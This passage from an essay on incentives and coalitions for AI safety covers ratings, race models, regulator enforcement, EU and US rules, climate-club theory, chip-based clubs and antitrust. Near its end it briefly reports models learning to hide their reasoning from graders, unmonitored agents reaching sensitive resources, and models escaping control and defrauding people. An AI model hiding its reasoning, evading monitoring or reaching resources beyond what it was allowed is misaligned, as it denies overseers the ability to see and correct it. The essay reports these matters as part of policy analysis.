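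*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes research on KLD's early ratings from the 1990s, which found that a favourable rating led firms to perform worse afterwards. One would expect this if companies treated the rating as approval they had already secured. The finding is a reason to make praise easy to withdraw, though it does not show that praise always backfires.

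Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's lists of environmental "concerns" summarised past performance fairly well, and that firms with more concerns had slightly more pollution and violations in later years. KLD's lists of "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution or violations. A coalition that followed this evidence would base penalties on documented failures and be slow to reward announced good practice.

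American manufacturers have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could check whether poorly rated firms cut them. AI developers have no comparable register of how dangerous their models are. This seriously weakens the comparison, because a better grade may show only that a developer improved its paperwork, not its models' safety.

### Rewards and sanctions in a race

Even a company that cares about its reputation may skip safety precautions if it fears losing to a rival. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever strategy has been earning more. Two developers race for a prize. In each round, a developer can take precautions, which cost money and keep its speed at 1, or skip them and move at a higher speed,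 s. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and developers that finish together share it. A winner that skipped precautions has a probability r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it gained.

Two careless developers finish s times as fast as two careful ones but lose their gains with probability r. If the prize is large, both do better by being careful when s(1 − r) is below 1, or equivalently when r exceeds 1 − 1/s.

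Care spreads by imitation only when the risk of disaster, r, is higher. Suppose a developer races once against a careful rival and once against a careless one. If it is careful, it gets half a prize from the first race and nothing from the second. If it is careless, it gets a whole prize and then half of one, s times as fast, unless disaster strikes. Care therefore spreads only if 3s(1 − r) is below 1, which means r must exceed 1 − 1/(3s).

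If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, carelessness is the better outcome for everyone in the model. Between 33% and 78%, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but competition pushes them towards carelessness. Above 78%, they take precautions without outside pressure.

The 33% threshold depends on the questionable assumption that a disaster destroys only the careless developer's own gains. If a disaster also harmed the public, precautions would be worth taking at lower risks, and competition would lead to the wrong result over a wider range. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, argues that many of the most severe risks from advanced AI may fall first and most directly on developers and immediate users. That may be true of some accidents but hardly of an engineered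 pandemic.

Tit for tat, in which a developer starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move, leaves the 78% threshold in this race unchanged. The main calculations use a prize of 10,000, compared with sales worth 4 in each round, and a careless rival has already pulled ahead by the time the other developer responds. To help, retaliation has to affect the rival's speed.

Han and colleagues therefore let careful developers slow down careless ones, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, though this also slows the careful developer. If both lose the same amount of speed, a sanction that halves the careless developer's speed cuts the careful developer's from 1 to 0.25. By the paper's formula, that sanction lowers the threshold from 78% to about 67%. A sanction strong enough to stop both developers lowers it to 33%.

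A careful developer can instead reward another by sharing staff or knowledge, which speeds up the recipient but slows the giver. This helps against careless rivals only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. Developers that give rewards remain rare because careful developers that accept help without giving any do better, but the few that give still help care to spread. Between the two thresholds, sanctions generally reduce carelessness at least as much as rewards do. The exceptions are rewards that slow the giver a lot and speed up the recipient much more, such as when the giver loses 1.5 in speed and the recipient gains 3.

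When risk is low, rewards instead work better than sanctions. Sanctions that are easy to impose and have strong effects suppress fast development that is beneficial in the model, while rewards do not. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) recounts that Han's group also found that unconditional sanctions can lower overall welfare in some short races. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when the risk is clearly high.

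A coalition for AI safety cannot adopt this advice as it stands, because its members disagree with their opponents about how high the risk is and so will also disagree about which half of the advice applies. A second problem is that the reward in the model is greater speed. People who want to keep the most responsible developer in the lead may be glad to offer that, but people who want a pause will not.

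### Why regulators may not enforce

If governments are to impose the sanctions, they need regulators willing to do so. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds regulators and users to an evolutionary model of this kind. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators whether to spend money on enforcement. When people use AI, regulators receive funding whether or not they enforce the rules.

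Under these assumptions, a regulator always does better by not enforcing the rules. Raising the penalty for unsafe developers makes no difference, because nobody imposes it. If adopting unsafe AI would leave users worse off, the model settles into a state with no enforcement, no safe development and no users.

Governments could pay regulators for catching violators, but then regulators gain from enforcing only while there are enough violators to catch. In one set of calculations, enforcement costs 0.5 and the reward is worth 1.5 after the cost of punishing. If everyone uses AI, enforcing is worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Complying costs developers 0.5 and being punished costs them 1.5, so they comply only while more than a third of regulators enforce. This can create a cycle in which enforcement makes developers comply, regulators stop enforcing, and developers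 break the rules again.

Users can break this cycle if they know regulators' records and refuse to use AI overseen by a regulator that neglects its job. That regulator then loses funding, even when every developer is behaving well. If funding is worth 4 to a regulator and enforcement costs it 0.5, enforcement is worthwhile and safe development can last. If enforcement costs 5, this conditional trust is not enough. Cutting the cost of testing frontier models might therefore do more for safety than raising fines.

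The model leaves out users choosing between AI systems, companies moving to a more lenient country, and most competition between developers. Few people know how well their AI regulator performs, though Alalawi and colleagues suggest that academics and commentators could tell them. Campaigners could do the same, which would put pressure on regulators as well as companies. *Trust or Check?* (2026) extends this work by treating trust as a decision to check less often. It finds that users should never trust developers completely, because companies could then shift growing risks onto them.

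### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different uses, to document them and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

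The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to prove in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

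The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that signing the code makes a company's dealings with the regulator easier but does not exempt it from the law. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories are following the code. Other companies have to report the measures they take instead, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and may face more requests for information and access to their models. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

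Companies receive the benefits when they sign the code, before the Commission has seen whether they keep their commitments. The Commission said it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. This is a sensible way to start if the Commission will withdraw the benefits from companies that break their commitments, but signing is weak evidence of careful conduct. Mistral, which signed the code, came last of nine in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 ratings, while Meta, which refused to sign, came fourth.

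Until August 2026 the Commission had few penalties it could threaten companies with. Since August 2 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) adds that the Commission can order companies to correct problems. These powers are the most severe measures available, whereas the code is one of the mildest.

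The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set asked about safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office chose these companies by their conduct, and a company could have avoided the request by publishing a summary or joining the talks.

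It is too early to say whether signatories get gentler treatment. The Commission has not named the companies it wrote to, and a request does not mean that a company broke the law, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. The recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed, so a signature probably does not spare a company from questions about safety.

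Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, distinguished more sharply between developers in October 2026. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* reports that ten developers had improved their data protection practices or agreed to, while X and xAI faced an investigation. The regulator said it would monitor the ten and keep working with developers that engaged constructively, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*. Meta was among the ten, so anyone who had classed it as uncooperative after its refusal in Brussels would have been wrong about its response in London.

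### Size thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also treat developers unequally, but mainly by size. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold.

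The size thresholds set a developer's duties and exemptions regardless of how careful or reckless it is, so they are not conditional treatment. They determine which developers the state watches, and there are good reasons to watch the largest first. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that new and dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear at the frontier, where there are few enough companies for a government to keep track of them.

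Ball is more critical of thresholds that depend on features of a model. As the frontier advances, a fixed threshold covers more companies, including small ones that may struggle to comply. It can also miss a model made capable by a new method. Ball says many thresholds would not have covered the first reasoning models, which improved through extra training after the main training run. He would regulate companies as a whole. The revenue test partly does this, but a start-up with billions of dollars in investment and few customers could build a very capable model and still fall below the threshold.

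The fines are also small. SB 53 allows up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the threshold. The EU's 3% fine would be $15 million for the same company. In terms of the worked example, these laws probably do more by making breaches easier to detect than by raising the penalty. They require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which gives investors, customers and campaigners information they can act on.

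### A liability safe harbour

Ball's own proposal offers companies a much larger reward. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose to be certified by one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. In return, the developer would get legal protection, called a safe harbour, from being sued for damages when a customer misused its model to harm somebody.

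A developer loses the protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body can withdraw it if the developer breaks the standards. The protection does not cover harm that the developer itself causes, for example if a model escapes during internal testing and defrauds people. Ball would also accept a weaker version that protects developers only when damage is below a limit, such as $500 million.

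The more a developer fears being sued, the more it would give up for the safe harbour. Ball thinks some liability already applies, but argues that makers of such a basic technology should generally not have to pay when their customers misuse it. If courts agreed, certification would be worth little and companies would have less reason to join. Groups that want the safe harbour to change conduct therefore need companies outside it to keep facing a real threat of lawsuits. If the standards turn out to be weak, victims will have lost a route to compensation and safety will have improved very little.

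Developers might also choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the government could revoke that body's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a lenient body. But this is a blunt instrument, as Ball says, and the government might hesitate to use it. If one body had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once because of one developer's failure. Developers could foresee that reluctance when choosing a body.

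## When a coalition that excludes some actors holds together

A coalition without an outside enforcer lasts only while its members prefer staying to leaving. A government can revoke a standards body's licence, but no authority has comparable power over sovereign states, and rival companies that agree to slow down may not find anyone to enforce their agreement. Outsiders may benefit from the members' restraint without exercising any themselves.

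### Internal and external stability

Economists worked out the basic theory for cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms in which some form a cartel that sets the price, and the others sell as much as they like at that price. Members hold back output to keep the price high. Outsiders get the same price without holding back, so they always earn more than members. The economist George Stigler had noticed a similar problem with mergers, whose promoters could expect "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm.

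A cartel is internally stable if no member would earn more by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would earn more by joining. Write M(k) for a member's profit when the cartel has k firms, and O(k) for an outsider's. A cartel of k firms is stable if

O(k − 1) ≤ M(k) and M(k + 1) ≤ O(k)

The first condition compares a firm's profit inside a cartel of k firms with its profit outside a cartel of k − 1, because the cartel shrinks when a member leaves. The price then falls, and the firm that left also has to sell at the lower price. A member may therefore stay even though outsiders earn more.

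D'Aspremont and colleagues proved that some stable cartel always exists when there is a finite number of identical firms. A cartel can start with one firm and add another whenever that firm would gain by joining. The new member will not want to leave, since it would lose what it gained. The cartel is stable once no outside firm wants to join or no firm is left outside. The stable cartel may be very small. In the paper's numerical example, the only stable size is three firms, however many more than three the industry has. If the industry consists of countless tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because one firm's departure has no effect on the price.

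A departure matters more when there are few actors, which is mildly encouraging for AI. Belfield (2024) estimates in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that rules for frontier AI can concentrate on the world's five to ten biggest companies.

### Why agreements tend to be small or weak

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties between countries whose shared good is a clean environment. No court can force a country to keep such a treaty, so the treaty must be self-enforcing. Barrett used one model to find a stable number of signatories. The other model is a repeated game in which countries must not be tempted to call off a punishment and renegotiate. In both models, treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

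The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of the first model with ten identical countries. Each country gains from everyone's pollution cuts and pays for its own, and the cost rises with the square of the cut. Signatories choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. Without a treaty, every country gets a net benefit of 3,800. With three signatories, each signatory gets 4,600 and each outsider gets 6,200. No outsider joins, because a fourth signatory would get only 5,600.

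If all ten countries signed, each would get 20,000. But a country that then left would get 32,600, because the other nine would still make large cuts. The only punishment in the model is that those nine would cut less than before, which is far too weak to keep the tenth country in. The three-country treaty achieves about 12% of the total gain from full cooperation.

Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a treaty can attract many signatories, but when many countries are involved, this happens only if cooperation would gain them very little. A long list of signatories may therefore mean that the treaty requires roughly what they would have done anyway. It is reasonable to suspect the same when dozens of states endorse a declaration on AI safety.

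### A worked example with penalties

A simpler example shows how penalties on outsiders can change this. Suppose ten actors, which could be states or companies, each choose whether to restrain their AI development. An actor that restrains itself loses c = 5 and gives every actor, including itself, b = 2. If all ten restrain themselves, each gets 20 − 5 = 15. If nobody does, each gets nothing.

An actor that leaves the coalition avoids the burden of restraint (c = 5) but loses the benefit that its own restraint brought it (b = 2). It therefore gains 3 by leaving, whatever the others do, so the coalition does not hold together without penalties. Staying is worthwhile only if actors outside the coalition face a penalty of at least c − b = 3.

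Now suppose each member can impose a penalty of 0.5 on every outsider, for instance by refusing to share something useful. An actor that leaves a coalition of k members faces penalties from the k − 1 members that remain.

| Members before anyone leaves | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving, no penalty | Payoff from leaving, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 10 | 7.5 |
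| 7 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| 8 | 11 | 14 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 15 | 18 | 13.5 |

In a coalition of seven, a member who leaves faces six penalties of 0.5, which exactly cancel the gain of 3. If actors stay when they are indifferent, a coalition of seven or more holds. It also grows, because an outsider would face 3.5 in penalties from seven members and is better off joining. A coalition of six loses a member, which makes leaving more attractive to the next one, and this continues until no members are left.

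Getting to seven members is difficult because nobody wants to be among the first few. One solution is a minimum participation clause, under which no member has to do anything until enough have signed. Hagen and Schneider (2017) report in *Boon or Bane?* that Barrett later showed such a clause, combined with a ban on trade with outsiders, could help sustain full cooperation. A pacing agreement between AI developers could likewise take effect only once a named set of companies had joined.

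The example has assumed that members lose nothing by penalising outsiders. Suppose instead that each member loses 0.2 for every outsider it penalises. The coalition then holds together only if at least eight of the ten actors join. If there were 20 actors, it would need 11, because the members would have more outsiders to penalise. A member might also keep up its restraint but secretly stop penalising outsiders, so the others have to monitor penalties as well as restraint.

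Some penalties benefit the members that impose them. If each member gains 0.2 per outsider from the penalty, five members are enough for the coalition to hold together. The kind of penalty can therefore matter as much as its size.

Actors also differ in how much they give up by restraining themselves. Suppose three of the ten give up only 3, four give up 5, and the last three give up 8. The three that give up least can form a stable coalition, because a penalty of 1 is enough to keep them in. None of the middle four will join it alone, but if all four join together, the coalition of seven is stable too. The last three stay out, since they would need a penalty of 6 and seven members can impose only 3.5. If the amounts rose in small steps from one actor to the next, actors could join one at a time, each making it worthwhile for the next to join.

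In AI, the actors with the most to lose from restraint may be the ones whose restraint matters most, such as a developer about to overtake its rivals. The example treats everyone's restraint as equally valuable, which is probably its least realistic assumption. If one reckless outsider could cause a catastrophe alone, a coalition of nine might deliver much less than nine-tenths of the benefit.

### Nordhaus's climate club

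The best-known proposal for holding a coalition together with penalties comes from climate economics. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that member countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Members would trade with one another without this tariff.

The tariff works through trade, which is outside the climate problem. If countries can respond to a polluter only by polluting more themselves, the punishment hurts them too, and they may not carry it out. A modest tariff can instead benefit a large importing country, because it lowers the price foreign sellers receive. This happens in the worked example where members gain from penalising outsiders.

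Nordhaus tested four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates in a model of 15 world regions. He counted a coalition as stable only if no group of regions could gain by switching sides together. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50 a ton, it took a tariff of about 5% to achieve nearly all of them.

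For example, suppose the carbon price is $25 and all other high-income countries have joined the coalition. Without a tariff, the United States loses $8.2 billion a year by joining, because it pays for large emissions cuts that mostly benefit others. A 4% tariff turns this loss into a gain of $44.1 billion.

The club fails when its target carbon price is too high for the tariff it imposes on non-members. With a target of $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in. At medium tariffs, the average carbon price paid worldwide was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. Campaigners for an AI treaty face a similar choice. A treaty that bans all frontier training needs much larger penalties than one that requires outside testing, and if the penalties are too small, the stricter treaty may produce less restraint than the weaker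 one.

### Retaliation and other objections

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not respond with tariffs of their own, and proposed changing trade law to prohibit such retaliation. Hagen and Schneider dropped this assumption and found that tariffs make a coalition more stable only if it is above a certain size. Tariffs make a smaller coalition less stable, because its members face retaliation from most of the world. Having no coalition at all is always stable in their model.

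The same happens in the worked example, where the coalition needs nine of the ten actors instead of seven if every outsider can also impose 0.5 on every member. This is a reason to build a coalition by other means first and to threaten outsiders only when few are left.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, were more optimistic, although they too allowed outsiders to retaliate. In their model a core group moves first, and its members set the tariffs that benefit them most at outsiders' expense. Every country then joins if the carbon price is not too high. With the European Union and the United States as the core, the highest price that keeps everyone in is $53 a ton, which cuts global emissions by 18.6%. With China also in the core, that price rises to $89, and emissions fall by 28%. The core probably explains much of the difference from Hagen and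 Schneider's result, because it gives the club a large membership from the start.

Real countries may not fit the roles these models require. Rowan (2024) argues in *Effective climate clubs require ambition, leverage and insulation* that a club needs members that want strong climate policy, have economic power over the laggards and can withstand retaliation. Rowan finds that countries do not necessarily have all three qualities, so a state that helps the club in one respect can weaken it in another.

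There is also a legal objection to the tariff. World trade rules require countries to treat their trading partners equally, and the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, notes that amending this rule would take a unanimous vote. The countries facing the tariff could therefore veto the amendment.

Iverson (2024) proposes a climate club with two tiers, in which second-tier countries avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of the average carbon price in the first tier. This gives first-tier countries an extra reason to raise their price, because second-tier countries must then raise theirs to avoid tariffs. In Iverson's model, the United States and the European Union form a stable first tier, and the arrangement achieves about a third of the efficient reduction in emissions. Bourany (2024) finds that the best club leaves out a few fossil-fuel producers. The losses from forcing in the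 actors for which restraint is most expensive can exceed the benefits.

These results all come from models, and no country has ever run a climate club with tariffs of this kind. AI also differs from carbon in important ways. A ton of carbon does the same damage wherever a country emits it, and governments can estimate emissions fairly well, but nobody can measure the danger of an AI project with similar confidence.

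### Clubs of states for AI

Proposals for AI clubs mostly replace the tariff with access to advanced chips. The United States and its allies control nearly every stage of making them. In O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, a legal scholar who previously worked at OpenAI sets out three commitments for member states:

- They regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes.
- They share the benefits of safe AI, especially with states that would otherwise get little.
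- They keep non-members from developing or acquiring high-risk systems.

A central organisation would set standards, and each state would put them into its own law. Inspectors and other members would check compliance. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

In terms of the worked example, shared benefits reduce what a member gives up by joining, and the loss of chips is the penalty for staying out. But O'Keefe warns that a state could collect its share, as chips or a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), and then leave. Access to a model that runs in another member's data centre would be safer, because the club could cut off that access.

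Nordhaus thought that sharing benefits could make a coalition unstable. If three countries split a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. A different pair can then overturn that deal. He preferred a club with one simple obligation for everyone, with an exception for poor countries. An AI club that bargained separately with each state over its share might have to keep renegotiating.

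Belfield proposes building a similar system in stages. An international agency would check that each country's regulation of frontier AI met a common standard, and countries without its approval could not import advanced chips. The United States, its allies and the leading Western companies might eventually train frontier models together. Belfield ranks this partnership above a project run by companies or by a single government for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. However, he considers it less secure than a national project and the least feasible of the three.

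Denying chips to outsiders is a strong penalty only while advanced AI needs huge numbers of chips that they cannot make. Belfield acknowledges that the proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms reduced that need. Denying chips also costs members more than a tariff would, because their chipmakers lose sales, so each member has some reason to let its own companies keep selling while the others enforce the ban.

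In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups for the export of advanced chips, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that by May 2025 the Trump administration planned to replace the rule before it took effect. A country that had changed its policies to qualify for better treatment would have gained little. Countries will value a coalition's benefits much less if one election can remove them.

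### Whether to include China

China is the hardest case for any of these clubs. It has several leading developers and is trying to make its own advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI within a small club of US allies. Belfield calls a joint US–China project "neither feasible nor desirable", because AI has military uses and the risk of espionage is very high. O'Keefe would open membership to most states that accept the rules, but does not decide whether to limit it to democracies.

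In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue instead that both countries would do best to back a single leading laboratory together, because a race for supremacy has serious disadvantages even though winning could bring huge rewards. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* adds that the rivalry has already held back an international framework for AI safety.

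Theory gives some support for including China. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, adding China to the core gave the core more market power, which allowed a much higher carbon price. The comparison is imperfect because the allies already control the chip supply, and China's power in an AI club would come from its developers and its growing chip industry. But a club without China would leave out the state best able to build frontier AI on its own. If China did, the members' restraint might mainly help it catch up.

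The effect of excluding China depends on whether it could gain entry by changing its conduct. If it loses access to chips whatever it does, the loss gives it no reason to regulate its developers more strictly. The coalition can then only try to slow China down, and its success depends on how well export controls work. If China could regain access by accepting inspections, the controls would give it an incentive to accept them. But the United States would have to be willing to lift the controls and inspectors would have to be able to detect cheating, and neither is certain.

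The international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, began without China. In September 2024 Belfield listed its members as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. China had committed to setting up its own institute. Barrett's theory predicts that such a network would last, because joint work on testing requires little of its members and none gains much by leaving. For the same reason, its survival is not evidence that the same states would stay together if they had to halt a profitable training run.

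In 2026 the United States and China discussed AI directly with each other. After a summit in September, the US announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*.

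An incident channel between the United States and China doesn't need penalties to hold together. Each government wants to know whether a cyberattack came from the other or from an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, and neither has to slow its AI development to find out. The United States can therefore treat China differently by issue, working with it on incidents while excluding it from the chip supply. It could also offer China something like Iverson's second tier, with lighter duties in return for partial access. But a promise to limit training would need verification and penalties, and nothing announced by early December 2026 included either.

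### Clubs of companies

Companies can form clubs faster than states can. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop and share safety practices, and set up a safety research fund with an initial $10 million. By 2025 Amazon and Meta had joined, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). xAI, Mistral and all the Chinese developers were still not members.

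In March 2025 the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members, though Felstead notes that it has published very few details. Companies can also cooperate directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when they ran safety tests on each other's models. Felstead lists other possibilities, including telling rivals about accidents and near misses, pooling computing power for safety work, and pausing together if a model crosses a danger threshold.

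Companies give up much more for some of these forms of cooperation than for others. A company benefits from hearing about a rival's accident, and describing its own brings only some embarrassment and legal risk. In a joint pause, each company loses revenue and perhaps its lead. The Forum could probably keep all its members as long as they only exchange information, but it would need penalties to hold them to a pause, and it has few.

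Withholding safety knowledge from a company is a particularly bad penalty because a developer that does not know how to prevent a dangerous failure may hurt everyone, whereas a climate club's tariff hurts the country that stays out. Publishing safety methods widely makes more sense, except where they would help attackers or speed up the AI race. A club of companies could then put pressure on outsiders through customers, for example if banks and hospitals bought only certified models.

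Companies discussed a more demanding club in September 2026, after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, supported him, as did Elon Musk. Business Today reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in talks and working on an industry standards body. Altman also said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in bringing in independent evaluators.

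Meta, Microsoft and Amazon belonged to the Forum but were not in the talks. Neither were Mistral, the Chinese developers or Musk's company, although Musk had backed the call. The three companies in the talks had received the top three grades in the Future of Life Institute's July ratings. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since companies that already take more precautions have less to change when they join.

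If its members were far enough ahead, a club of three could still slow down and use the time for safety work until the nearest outsider caught up. After that, they would lose market share with every further month of restraint, and an outsider could take the lead. The length of the slowdown would therefore depend heavily on the companies left out, such as Meta and xAI, which both have the money to build large models.

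The talks also lacked a government willing to enforce their result. Altman reportedly told employees that the companies would have to create the standards body without relying on Washington to lead. Business Today reported that President Trump was calling the safety concerns a "hoax" at the time and attacking the companies' efforts to slow development. Without public enforcement, a member that broke the agreement would risk its reputation and the others' cooperation. That risk may not deter a company that expects the race to end soon, as the repeated game in the discussion of rewards showed.

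### Antitrust law

Rival companies that agree to produce less are a cartel. The theory of stable coalitions began with this case, and the law has good reasons to forbid it. Companies can normally make a promise binding by signing a contract, but courts in many countries will not enforce an agreement to restrict competition. Antitrust law can therefore deter companies from agreeing to slow down and deprive them of the easiest way to hold one another to such an agreement.

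Felstead identifies four kinds of legal risk in AI safety cooperation under US law: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing markets and sharing commercially sensitive information. A joint pause comes closest to restricting output. Joint testing is much easier to defend because it doesn't have to affect what anyone sells. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies from cooperation that is legal.

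Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what companies may do together. In 2026 it proposed a limited waiver that would let them coordinate on safety. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who disclosed the proposal, said the three companies did not need one to work together on safety, according to Business Today. Both companies could be right if they mean different activities. Sharing test methods probably needs no special permission, but agreeing on a date to resume training might.

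On September 18, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The claim looks hard to prove if it rests only on public statements, because executives can agree in public without making a deal. Private talks about a slowdown would give such plaintiffs more evidence. Even a weak case can make company lawyers cautious about future meetings.

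In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported in *AI & Antitrust* that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead is more open to legislation and suggests modelling it on existing laws that protect joint research and information sharing. US regulators had general guidelines that recognised the benefits of cooperation between competitors, but they withdrew them in 2024.

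Safety campaigners have their own reasons to be wary of a broad exemption. Three leading developers with legal immunity could write standards that suited their products and that smaller rivals could not afford to meet. They could also agree to delay an expensive safeguard and describe the delay as coordination. A narrow exemption could reduce both risks by covering only named activities, such as joint testing or a pause with a fixed end date. It would also require the companies to admit any developer that met the standards and to publish their agreements.

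A company can avoid breaking antitrust law by slowing down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its latest model in November. But it then bears all the losses from slowing down and gets only a small part of the benefit, so few companies are likely to do it for long. A statute that required every frontier developer to slow down would remove the antitrust problem within one country, because each company would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals. The statute still wouldn't cover developers abroad.

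## Disagreement over which companies are partners

A company that takes more care than its rivals usually pays for it in lost sales or lost time. Some people in the coalition want to make up part of that cost by working for the most careful developer, buying from it or defending it in public. The usual candidate is Anthropic, and the argument for backing it has four premises:

- Anthropic is safer than its rivals.
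- Support increases its influence.
- Rivals copy its safety practices, which supporters call a "race to the top".
- People who support it can still criticise it.

If it matters enough who builds superintelligence first, a careful company would be worth backing even if no other company copied it. Either way, the argument for backing Anthropic depends on it being safer than the others.

### How much safer Anthropic is

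Anthropic ranked first overall and in five of the six domains in the Future of Life Institute's July ratings (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, an outside observer, also sees a gap between Anthropic and other developers. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he writes that Anthropic works hard on its safety culture and that its technical staff show a much greater sense of responsibility than those elsewhere. He thinks OpenAI's problems run deeper. The week he wrote the essay, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers. But Mowshowitz also meets people at Anthropic who believe good operations will be enough to get them through, which he considers a serious mistake.

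People who worry about present harms see less difference between AI developers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic has always fallen short because it concentrates on future catastrophes instead of the harm chatbots can do today. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal Mexican government data.

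Anthropic also makes mistakes of the kind it warns about. Mowshowitz's review of its August 2026 risk report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covers several. The company repeatedly exposed its models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. It trained directly on misaligned behaviour in a production run, and in one case it let unmonitored agents reach sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these mistakes, but they are evidence that the best-rated developer is still some way from safe.

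Supporters also need the lead to last, which depends on who controls the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' interests against a social mission. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders joins them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more testing.

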